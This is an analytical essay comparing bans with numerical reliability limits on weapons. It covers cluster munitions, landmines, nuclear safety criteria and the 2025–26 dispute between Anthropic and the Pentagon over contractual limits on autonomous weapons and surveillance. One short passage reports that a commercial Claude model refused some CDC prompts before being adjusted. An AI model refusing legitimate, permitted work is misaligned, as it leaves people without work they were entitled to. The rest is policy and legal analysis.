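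The Convention's definition of cluster munitions also contains technical tests. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy and disable itself. Drafters chose these features instead of a maximum dud rate. The treaty therefore permits some munitions that find their own targets after launch, even though many people regard it as a model for banning autonomous weapons.

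Supporters of technical limits sought their own treaty. Countries including the main military powers negotiated for several years under an older convention on conventional weapons. Their draft would have banned the oldest cluster munitions and set technical standards for newer ones. The negotiations failed in November 2011, partly because supporters of the ban thought the draft would make cluster munitions respectable again. Military powers may accept a numerical limit more readily than a ban, but in this case the limit was harder to turn into a treaty.

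The moral case against cluster munitions still has some influence in Washington. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran for using cluster munitions, which he called an "inherently indiscriminate" type of weapon. Human Rights Watch pointed out that this contradicts US policy, which treats them as legitimate. The group dates the last US use to 2009, although there have been unverified reports of US or Israeli use in Iran in 2026.

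### Landmines that must destroy themselves

The rules on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them, allow a closer comparison. In 1996 countries amended a protocol on mines to add maximum failure rates for those that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

- No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. A backup feature, usually a battery that runs down, disables mines that fail to destroy themselves.

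If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain intact after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. The protocol allows other antipersonnel mines to last indefinitely if the army keeps them inside a marked, monitored and fenced area.

The next year, countries agreed on the Ottawa treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines no matter how reliably they self-destruct. Most countries joined it, but the United States joined only the amended protocol.

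#### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

The US figures for self-destructing mines were far better than the protocol required. According to GAO's *U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War*, the Pentagon rated their self-destruct feature as 99.99% reliable, after tests of almost 67,000 mines left none live. By the zero-failure rule, that many successes would support an even lower failure rate, below about one in 22,000, if wartime conditions matched test conditions.

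US forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the Gulf War, so the official rate implied about 12 duds. A clearance company reported finding 1,977 duds in one of Kuwait's seven sectors. Even if there were no others, that would be a failure rate of about 1.7%, nearly 170 times the official figure.

The true rate is uncertain. The company reported 746 duds of one anti-tank mine, although the Pentagon said it had fired only 432 mines of that type. Army officials suspected that the company had misidentified some of the objects, but gave GAO no alternative data. The Pentagon also complained that GAO's draft contained factual errors. But the Pentagon's programme manager visited the clearance work and judged its methods and records thorough and accurate.

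Even a failure rate of 1.7% would have met the protocol's limit, which allows up to 10% of mines to fail to destroy themselves. A numerical treaty limit that cautious governments will accept may be loose enough to allow a weapon that performs far worse than its makers claim.

#### Changes in US landmine policy

Since the 1990s, presidents have repeatedly changed where US forces may use antipersonnel mines, but have kept a commitment to mines that destroy themselves:

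| Policy | Where US forces may use antipersonnel mines | Must the mines destroy themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996–98 | Only Korea after 2003, as a goal | Yes, except in Korea |
| George W. Bush, 2004 | No geographic limit | Yes, everywhere after 2010 |
| Obama, 2014 | Only Korea | Yes |
| Trump, 2020 | No geographic limit, but only in exceptional circumstances | Yes |
| Biden, 2022 | Only Korea | Yes |
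| Trump, 2025 | No geographic limit, but only in major contingencies or exceptional circumstances | Yes |

When President Trump cancelled the Obama policy in 2020, the White House argued that the policy could put US troops at "a severe disadvantage". Biden restored the geographic limit in 2022, then agreed in November 2024 to give antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. The Stimson Center called this a reversal of longstanding policy. Ukraine was still a member of the Ottawa treaty, which forbids its members to acquire such mines.

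The latest change came on 2 December 2025, when Hegseth signed a memorandum that again ended the geographic limit and gave combatant commanders authority to use the mines. The Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, still requires every activated mine to be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a backup that disables it. The department describes this requirement as stricter, in some respects, than the protocol, which exempts some hand-placed mines. Hegseth ordered a new policy within 90 days, but none seems to have appeared, so the interim rules presumably still apply.

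This is the best evidence here for the durability argument. The same government applied a near-ban and a technical standard to the same weapon, mostly through policies of similar rank. It dropped the near-ban twice in six years but kept the technical standard under leaders who had little interest in the humanitarian case for a ban. Self-destructing mines also suit the army, because its own soldiers may have to cross the minefield later. In the Gulf War, some US commanders avoided using mines for fear of killing their own troops.

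But the standard didn't stop US forces from using the mines they had, because they had already given up their long-lived ones. The near-ban would have stopped them from using most of the mines they had left. The protocol also supported the standard, since a president who abandoned the standard completely would have had to break or leave a treaty. And part of the standard is a prohibition, because it forbids mines without a self-destruct device however well they perform in other ways.

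#### Countries leaving the Ottawa treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, and their governments wanted to be able to mine their frontiers if Russia attacked. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty.

Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa treaty because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing country is at war. The drafters included this rule to stop governments from abandoning the ban when they most wanted mines. It may also have encouraged Russia's neighbours to leave early, since they would have lost the option once a war began. Ukraine sought to suspend the treaty instead, but several members disputed its right to do so.

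None of the five countries that left has withdrawn from the amended protocol. As with US policy, a technical limit outlasted a ban of the same legal rank, probably for a similar reason. Finland can comply with the protocol by fencing and guarding its long-lived mines, so it had no need to withdraw from it. Staying in a treaty also doesn't show that a country obeys it. Russia belongs to the protocol and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine.

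About 160 countries remain in the Ottawa treaty. The five departures are a serious loss because they include some of the members with the strongest military reasons to use mines. But most members have kept the ban for more than 25 years without needing a technical standard to justify it.

### Nuclear weapons and the one-in-a-billion criterion

The most durable numbers apply to accidents that no government wants. In January 1968 a US bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Two months later Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set out limits for new weapons. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed:

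- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions
- one in a million in each accident or other abnormal event, such as a fire or a crash

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each accident had involved one weapon, and every weapon had exactly met the second criterion, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion across the 32 accidents would have been about one in 31,000.

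No laboratory could prove compliance by trial, because proof for the normal-conditions criterion alone would take about three billion weapon lifetimes without a detonation. Engineers at Sandia, which is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, instead looked for designs whose safety depended on a few things they could test.

The parts that can trigger a nuclear bomb's explosion sit behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Electricity can cross the barrier only through a pair of switches called strong links, which engineers build to survive heat and impact. Each switch lets electricity through only when it receives the correct signal, typically a sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds. A random sequence would match about once in 17 million attempts. Behind the barrier is also a weak link, such as a capacitor, that the bomb needs to detonate but that stops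 working at a fairly low temperature. If an aircraft carrying the bomb catches fire, the weak link should fail before the strong links do, leaving the bomb unable to detonate.

This replaces an impossible test with several manageable ones. Engineers can heat the links in an oven to see which fails first, or look for kinds of damage that would let electricity bypass the barrier. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 accidents and their failures are independent, both will fail in one accident in a million. Independence matters most, because the multiplication would be invalid if a single crash could crush both safeguards.

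The first US bomb with all these features entered production in 1977, and the criteria still apply to US nuclear weapons. Being numerical is only one reason they have lasted. Commanders, presidents and the public all wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear explosion, which could have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The criteria also don't stop a president from using a weapon deliberately. And a permanent group of specialists supported them, at laboratories that belonged to a civilian agency, not the air force or navy.

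The criteria may have lasted partly because nobody could measure the probabilities directly. A programme manager is unlikely to face news reports that a warhead's accident risk is three in a million. Disputes are more likely to be about whether engineers have overlooked something, and the criteria can stay the same through those disputes.

Even with this support, the numbers were slow to affect weapons already in service. In 1974 Sandia urged the government to modify or retire older weapons that lacked modern safeguards, but some stayed in use for many more years. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took one type of nuclear missile off bombers on alert because of concern about what a fire might do to it. Later that year a panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell told Congress that parts of the stockpile still needed safety improvements. The armed forces wanted to avoid accidents, but they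 also wanted to keep the weapons they had and spend the money on new ones.

The 2017 cluster munition policy had the same weakness, since it was stricter about new purchases than about old stocks. A limit on the error rate of autonomous drones might similarly do little about thousands of drones an army had bought before the limit took effect.

Only part of the nuclear approach would transfer to such drones. Engineers could build a separate switch that keeps a warhead locked until the drone enters an approved area, then test the switch thoroughly. That would reduce the risk of an attack in the wrong town. The switch wouldn't help the drone tell a soldier from a farmer inside the approved area, because the warhead would already be unlocked there.

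The nuclear criteria also can't be usefully compared with a ban. A treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it, and it addresses possession and use more than accidents.

### How the limits fared under the five pressures

| Pressure | US 1% rule on cluster munitions | Cluster munition ban | Self-destruct standard for mines | Mine bans and near-bans | Nuclear criteria |
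|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leaders | Obama kept it; Trump's Pentagon replaced it | All members but one have stayed | US presidents of both parties kept it | Trump ended the US near-ban twice | Every president since 1968 has kept them |
| Urgent need | Biden overrode the matching export law for Ukraine | Lithuania left | Little conflict with what armies wanted | Five countries left and Ukraine suspended | Old weapons stayed in service for years |
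| Technical progress | Better munitions can pass | Some advanced munitions are exempt | Mines that destroy themselves can pass | Better mines remain forbidden | Better parts made compliance easier |
| Weaker enforcer | No strong outside enforcer to begin with | About half of members report regularly | Little checking of results in war | Relies mainly on members and campaigners | Laboratories have kept their role |
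| Redefinition | "Advanced features" became an alternative to 1% | Definition unchanged | Definition of an acceptable mine largely unchanged | Ottawa definition unchanged | Limits unchanged |

How well the cluster munition limits held closely tracked their legal rank. A deputy secretary replaced the Pentagon policy, a president's administration repeatedly overrode the statute, and the treaty lost one member. These cases provide little evidence about whether a failure rate or a ban holds better, because the policy and the statute both set a failure rate and only the treaty set a ban. The treaty also covers different countries, most of which had less use for the weapons.

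Landmines allow two comparisons between a ban and a technical limit of roughly equal rank, one between US policies and one between treaties. The technical limit lasted longer in both, but it was also more permissive. Isolating the effect of wording would require comparing a ban with a numerical limit that restricted the armed forces about as much.

The 1% rule comes closest to a numerical limit as restrictive as a ban, because almost all US cluster munitions would have failed it. Shanahan removed it before it could restrict their use. This suggests that a numerical limit lasts when the weapons that leaders want can meet it, and is about as vulnerable as a ban when they can't. If the Pentagon set a maximum error rate for autonomous drones, it would probably keep the limit while the drones it preferred passed. It might not keep the limit in a war if the only drones available failed.

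These cases are limited evidence for a general claim. They are unusually well known, and a search for numerical limits that officials quietly dropped might give a different impression. The six withdrawals from the two bans also share a cause, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so they are not independent failures. Some bans, including the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, have lasted without much trouble, perhaps because few armies badly wanted to use the weapons.

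A better study would list every ban and numerical limit that a few governments had placed on weapons since, say, 1960, including the forgotten ones. Researchers would estimate how much of the country's stock each one excluded when it took effect, and compare bans with numerical limits that excluded similar shares.

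## Company limits on military AI and the Anthropic dispute

A company that sells AI to an army can set its own limits without waiting for a government to act. It has three main ways to do this, and each depends on the buyer's consent.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product, and a contract term turns such a rule into a promise by a particular customer. Both are hard to enforce if the supplier can't see how the customer uses the product. If an army uses the product on a classified network for an attack that breaks its promise, the supplier may first learn of it from the press. The supplier can then end the contract, but too late to prevent the attack.

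A technical safeguard is part of the product. Developers can, for example, train a model to refuse certain requests or run a separate program that blocks them. Such safeguards work even if the customer is untrustworthy, but the customer can test the model first and reject it or ask for changes. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

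Unlike other buyers, the US government can also threaten to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to meet national defence needs.

### Google's promise not to build AI for weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used the company's AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a list of AI uses it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, though Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity.

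This was a purely ethical prohibition, so even a perfectly accurate weapon would have violated it. But Google had made the promise to the public, not to a customer, and its leaders could drop it at any time, which they did on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. By the end of the year, the Pentagon was using Google's Gemini model on its new AI platform, GenAI.mil.

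Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist to restrict military use of Gemini.

Google's pledge lasted almost seven years and ended without a public government order. This fits the idea that a moral limit disappears when leaders stop believing in it, but Google's executives could have deleted a promise about error rates just as easily.

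### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While these restrictions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

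The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model after delivering it.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into all the department's AI contracts.

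On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive published the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Success would have removed Anthropic's main stated reason for refusing, which is why some critics complain that a limit based on reliability expires once the models are reliable enough.

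Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance, by contrast, as "incompatible with democratic values". He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would do this better, so technical progress would strengthen the objection.

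Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability and its limit on surveillance mainly on principle, and it presented both to the Pentagon at the same time. The two reasons overlapped somewhat. Amodei also wrote that autonomous weapons need oversight that doesn't yet exist, and he had told the Pentagon that surveillance systems might collect more about Americans than their users intended.

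### From the ultimatum to the blacklist

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions to the company's limits on 4 December 2025. He said the Pentagon would have had to call the company "in real time" to ask for one.

The offer seems to have made the dispute worse. Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", though the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. An officer would understandably dislike such a role, because a ship's crew with 90 seconds to respond to incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval.

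On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

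According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", the two uses in dispute. Anthropic replied that the latest contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on preventing these uses, Fortune (2026) reported.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

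### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. The older law, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The newer law, passed in 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and Congress required challenges under it to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

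In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no fair chance to respond first. Government lawyers no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. They worried only that the company might hide something in a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. A week later, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the department still stood by the blacklist.

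The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. This was enough to create a risk under the 2018 law, even if Anthropic had "noble intentions", because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that restricts its model because the model is unreliable has no more protection than one that restricts it on moral grounds.

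Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. Lin's decision set aside the designation under section 3252, but the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in late November that the court would probably agree,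 because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

By then the Pentagon had said it no longer used Anthropic's products. Anthropic kept its two limits, even though it estimated the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But the limits no longer restrict the Pentagon, which can use other companies' models.

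### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the blacklisting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. The terms are quite different, though:

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military uses, with two firm exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
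| Autonomous weapons | No use in lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic can't see prompts or change the model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and can update its safeguards |

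OpenAI's clause on weapons is only as strict as the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An autonomous weapon that had passed senior review might well comply with the contract. OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is reasonable for a drone whose radio the enemy is jamming, but a drone with a working link could in principle receive its targets from a distant data centre. OpenAI's staff and monitoring software would then have to detect that use.

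OpenAI says the contract preserves current laws and policies on autonomous weapons, even if the government later changes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording doesn't do this. This matters because the Pentagon is due to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The contract's sentence on testing cites the directive of 25 January 2023 by date, but the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy". If the new directive weakened the rules on both testing and human control, OpenAI would have a better argument for keeping the old test duty than the old rules on human control. This slightly favours writing limits as test requirements, though the difference in wording may be an accident of drafting.

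On 2 March the two sides added stronger wording on surveillance. It bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, which was Amodei's main example. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The amendment didn't change the clause on weapons.

Within days of rejecting Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon accepted an amendment with a fairly explicit limit on surveillance, a limit Anthropic had defended on principle. It conceded less on autonomous weapons, where Anthropic had based its case on reliability. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the Pentagon accepted limits more readily when they were justified by reliability. However, the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so it may have given up little by accepting the amendment.

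### Why the Pentagon rejected both limits

The Pentagon most likely objected to a supplier making the decision. Hegseth complained about a veto privately and publicly, and his department said it didn't want the two forbidden uses. If that is true, the dispute was over authority, and giving a different reason for the same restriction would not have helped.

OpenAI's agreement is evidence against this explanation. OpenAI runs its own safeguards, keeps staff involved and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. In practice, this may give OpenAI more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may have cared more about the formal principle of "all lawful purposes" than about practical control. It has since become stricter about control too, as NSPM-11 prohibits vendors from disabling systems.

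Another possibility is that the reliability claim failed because it had no agreed test behind it. Amodei didn't say what error rate would be acceptable or who would measure it. By the definitions used here, Anthropic's limit was therefore a prohibition with a technical reason, not a test requirement. A test requirement might have let Claude select targets after DOT&E had watched it complete 2,995 realistic trials without choosing a wrong one. The zero-failure rule requires that many trials for a claim of 99.9% reliability. The Pentagon's own testers would have made the decision, so Hegseth could not have called it a company veto.

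Nobody seems to have proposed such a clause, and it would have been hard to write. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI doesn't cover generative models like Claude, so the two sides would have had to agree on a method first. Anthropic might also have refused, because if Claude had passed, the company would have had to allow a use it still thought needed better oversight. The Pentagon did accept a sentence about testing in OpenAI's contract, but the sentence only repeated a duty the department already had.

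The third explanation is that wording mattered little once the dispute became political. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth attacked its "ideology". The company had already clashed with the administration over AI regulation and chip exports. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The D.C. Circuit's majority disagreed and held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

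These explanations may apply to different stages of the dispute. The question of who decides is the best explanation for why the Pentagon rejected the limits in January and February, while the negotiations were still polite. Politics helps explain why it then tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, when it could have bought another model. The lack of a test probably mattered less, since officials showed little sign of disputing Claude's reliability.

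The dispute is therefore good evidence that a technical reason doesn't protect a limit when the buyer rejects the supplier's right to set one. It is much weaker evidence about test requirements that Congress or the Pentagon might set, because the armed forces already accept their authority. A better test would be a supplier quietly offering the Pentagon a choice between a flat ban and a measurable standard that government testers would judge.

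### The case for leaving limits to elected governments

There is a serious democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss a private company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

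A single set of public rules would also be easier to follow than each company's own limits. Suppose a headquarters uses models from four companies, each with its own definition of an autonomous weapon. An officer planning an attack would need to know which model had contributed to which part of the plan, and might need a lawyer to interpret each contract. If one company changed its policy during a war, the plan might have to change as well. Public rules would apply even to suppliers that set no limits of their own.

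Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic and the Pentagon still disagreed about whether a company can sell a product for some uses and refuse others. Companies routinely do this. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, sets a maximum safe speed because it knows more than the pilot about when the wings will break. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its limits similarly came from knowing how its models fail.

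This comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. A developer has special knowledge of its model's errors, but it has no particular authority on how much privacy Americans should have, so the Pentagon's argument that elected officials should decide is much stronger for surveillance.

But "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to elected officials only if they have made one. No US statute sets an error rate for autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve their attacks, and an appointed official can rewrite the directive that governs these weapons. Anyone who thinks companies should not fill this gap has good reason to want Congress to do so.

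## What a reliability standard leaves out

If Congress set a maximum error rate for autonomous weapons, some drone would probably meet it eventually. Such a drone might wrongly attack people in 10 of 10,000 strikes, where soldiers in the same conditions would have done so in 50. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would still want to ban it. This example helps show which of their objections depend on machines making mistakes.

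### A limit that ends when the weapon passes

A test requirement, like Anthropic's reliability-based limit on autonomous weapons, only delays a weapon that engineers can improve until it passes. A delay won't satisfy people who think machines should never choose whom to kill. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the ethical concern is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

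A reliability standard can delay a weapon's use for years. Suppose a drone chooses wrongly in one trial out of 20, and the standard allows one error in 1,000. The drone will need about 11 years to reach the standard if engineers halve the error rate every two years, but less than three if they halve it every six months.

Lifting the limit at that point may also be right. People who opposed the drone only because it killed too many of the wrong people no longer have a reason to oppose it. With the imagined figures, keeping it out of use would lead to 40 more wrongful attacks in every 10,000.

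Drafters could also tie the standard to the best alternative instead of a fixed number. The law of war already requires something similar, since attackers must take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, including in their choice of weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this duty may require a commander to choose a different weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike or warn civilians. Under a relative standard, a drone that outperformed soldiers in 2026 would have to outperform the army's other options in 2035. Autonomous weapons could keep passing if they stayed ahead of the alternatives, but no fixed level of reliability would satisfy the standard permanently.

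### A perfect hit on the wrong person

Suppose a militia moves its fighters in white pickup trucks of one model, and an army orders a drone that recognises that model. On the test range the drone classifies 2,995 vehicles in a row correctly, including similar trucks from other makers, and it passes. The army then sends it to a district with 40 of these pickups. The militia uses only ten of them, but the drone destroys all 40.

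The drone made no errors under its specification, but the attack was unlawful from the moment of launch, at least on the ICRC's reading of the law. The ICRC considers activating a weapon to be an indiscriminate attack if commanders can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger its strikes. Its example is a weapon that is meant to target soldiers in converted utility trucks but strikes similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

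The testers checked the drone's choices against a definition of the target that someone else had written. If that definition is bad, a more reliable drone makes the result worse. A drone that missed half the pickups would have spared about 15 of the 30 civilian ones.

Supporters of testing can reply that this was a failure of validation. If the testers had counted civilian pickups as errors, the drone would have failed, because its camera can't tell who is using a truck. This is a good reply where testers can label every vehicle on the range. A tank or a warship is a military target by nature, so its label stays the same, but a truck that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. It might carry soldiers in the morning and vegetables in the afternoon, and look the same on the drone's camera both times.

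Better validation doesn't help if the people who write the target definition don't care about the law. A government could define the target as every man of fighting age in a district, and a drone could apply that definition with almost no errors. Some soldiers would refuse an order to attack those men. The comparison of ten wrongful attacks with 50 is valid only if an honest person decided who counted as a target, so a limit on error rates needs a separate rule on whom or what the weapon may attack.

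### Judgements without an agreed answer

Testers know whether an object on their range is a tank, but they often can't be sure of the right answer for two other judgements the law of war requires.

It can be hard to tell whether an enemy has surrendered. The ICRC points out that no single gesture means surrender everywhere. Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, but Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle can look much like one about to raise it, especially to a sensor that records only shapes and movements. Wounded soldiers may lie still or wave towards the enemy for help. They can go from lawful targets to protected people within seconds.

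A cautious rule would avoid some of these disputes. The drone could hold its fire whenever someone raises both hands, drops a weapon or stops moving, and testers could check this by staging thousands of such cases. But enemy soldiers would learn the rule, and some would walk past the drone with their hands up and rifles on their backs. Commanders would soon ask for a less cautious rule.

The other judgement is proportionality, deciding whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that machines might be able to make much of this judgement. Armed forces already have standard methods for estimating how many civilians a strike will harm, and commanders could set a conservative ceiling for each type of target. If the ceiling for a tank were one civilian, testers could put dummies around old tanks and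 see whether the weapon held its fire.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed software that would block any attack that broke the legal rules coded into it. He argued that robots could eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, partly because a robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) summarises his moral position as the view that robots are justified if fewer people die than when humans fight.

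The ICRC is much more doubtful. The military value of destroying the same kind of object changes during a war. A tank that blocks a vital bridge at noon may hardly matter by evening, when its army is retreating. Commanders also have to consider foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power. Governments have long disagreed about whether to weigh each strike separately or as part of a larger attack. If 12 drones destroy 12 radars to let bombers through, destroying one radar may gain little by itself but much as part of the operation.

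The tests with dummies could therefore show that the drone obeys its ceiling, but not that the ceiling was still right when the drone fired. This is a real gap, though human commanders have no pass mark for proportionality either. Researchers could compare how a machine and a panel of experienced officers judge the same 200 imagined attacks. If the machine disagreed with the officers no more often than they disagreed with each other, it would be hard to call its judgement worse than theirs. But the comparison would measure only agreement, and the officers could all be wrong. It would also use written descriptions, which leave out the hardest part of recognising surrender.

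### Who answers for the remaining mistakes

Even if everyone accepts the figures, the imagined drone still makes ten wrongful attacks. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft's targeting works as intended. It might, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow then asks whom a court should try for the war crime, and argues as follows:

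1. A just war requires that people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers aren't responsible, because they built a machine that learns and acts in ways they couldn't predict.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because the machine's choices were outside the commander's control.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

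A low error rate doesn't answer this argument, which applies to each of the ten attacks. But Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, and objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to blame anyone. Sparrow is also writing about very advanced machines that act on something like beliefs and values of their own. A drone that compares shapes with a list of vehicles is much simpler, and its designers and commander have fewer excuses.

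Simpson and Müller reject even the argument about advanced machines. They compare these machines with child soldiers, who may be too young to bear full blame for a killing. The adults who armed the children are plainly responsible, and Simpson and Müller argue that people who send out a machine that is not competent to fight are responsible too.

In Simpson and Müller's bridge example, a public authority decides how reliable a bridge must be and in what conditions, which they call its tolerance level. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If the river rises higher than it normally does in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame.

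On this view, a test requirement makes it easier to assign responsibility because it records what the manufacturer had to achieve and where the commander could use the weapon. A commander who launched a drone over a busy harbour when it was approved only for the open sea could not easily blame the software. Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths would still be nobody's fault, as with the flood, but they think it matters more whether the weapon distributes the risks of war fairly. The imagined drone probably would, because it makes the villagers safer too, but a drone that protected its own side's soldiers by putting villagers in more danger might not.

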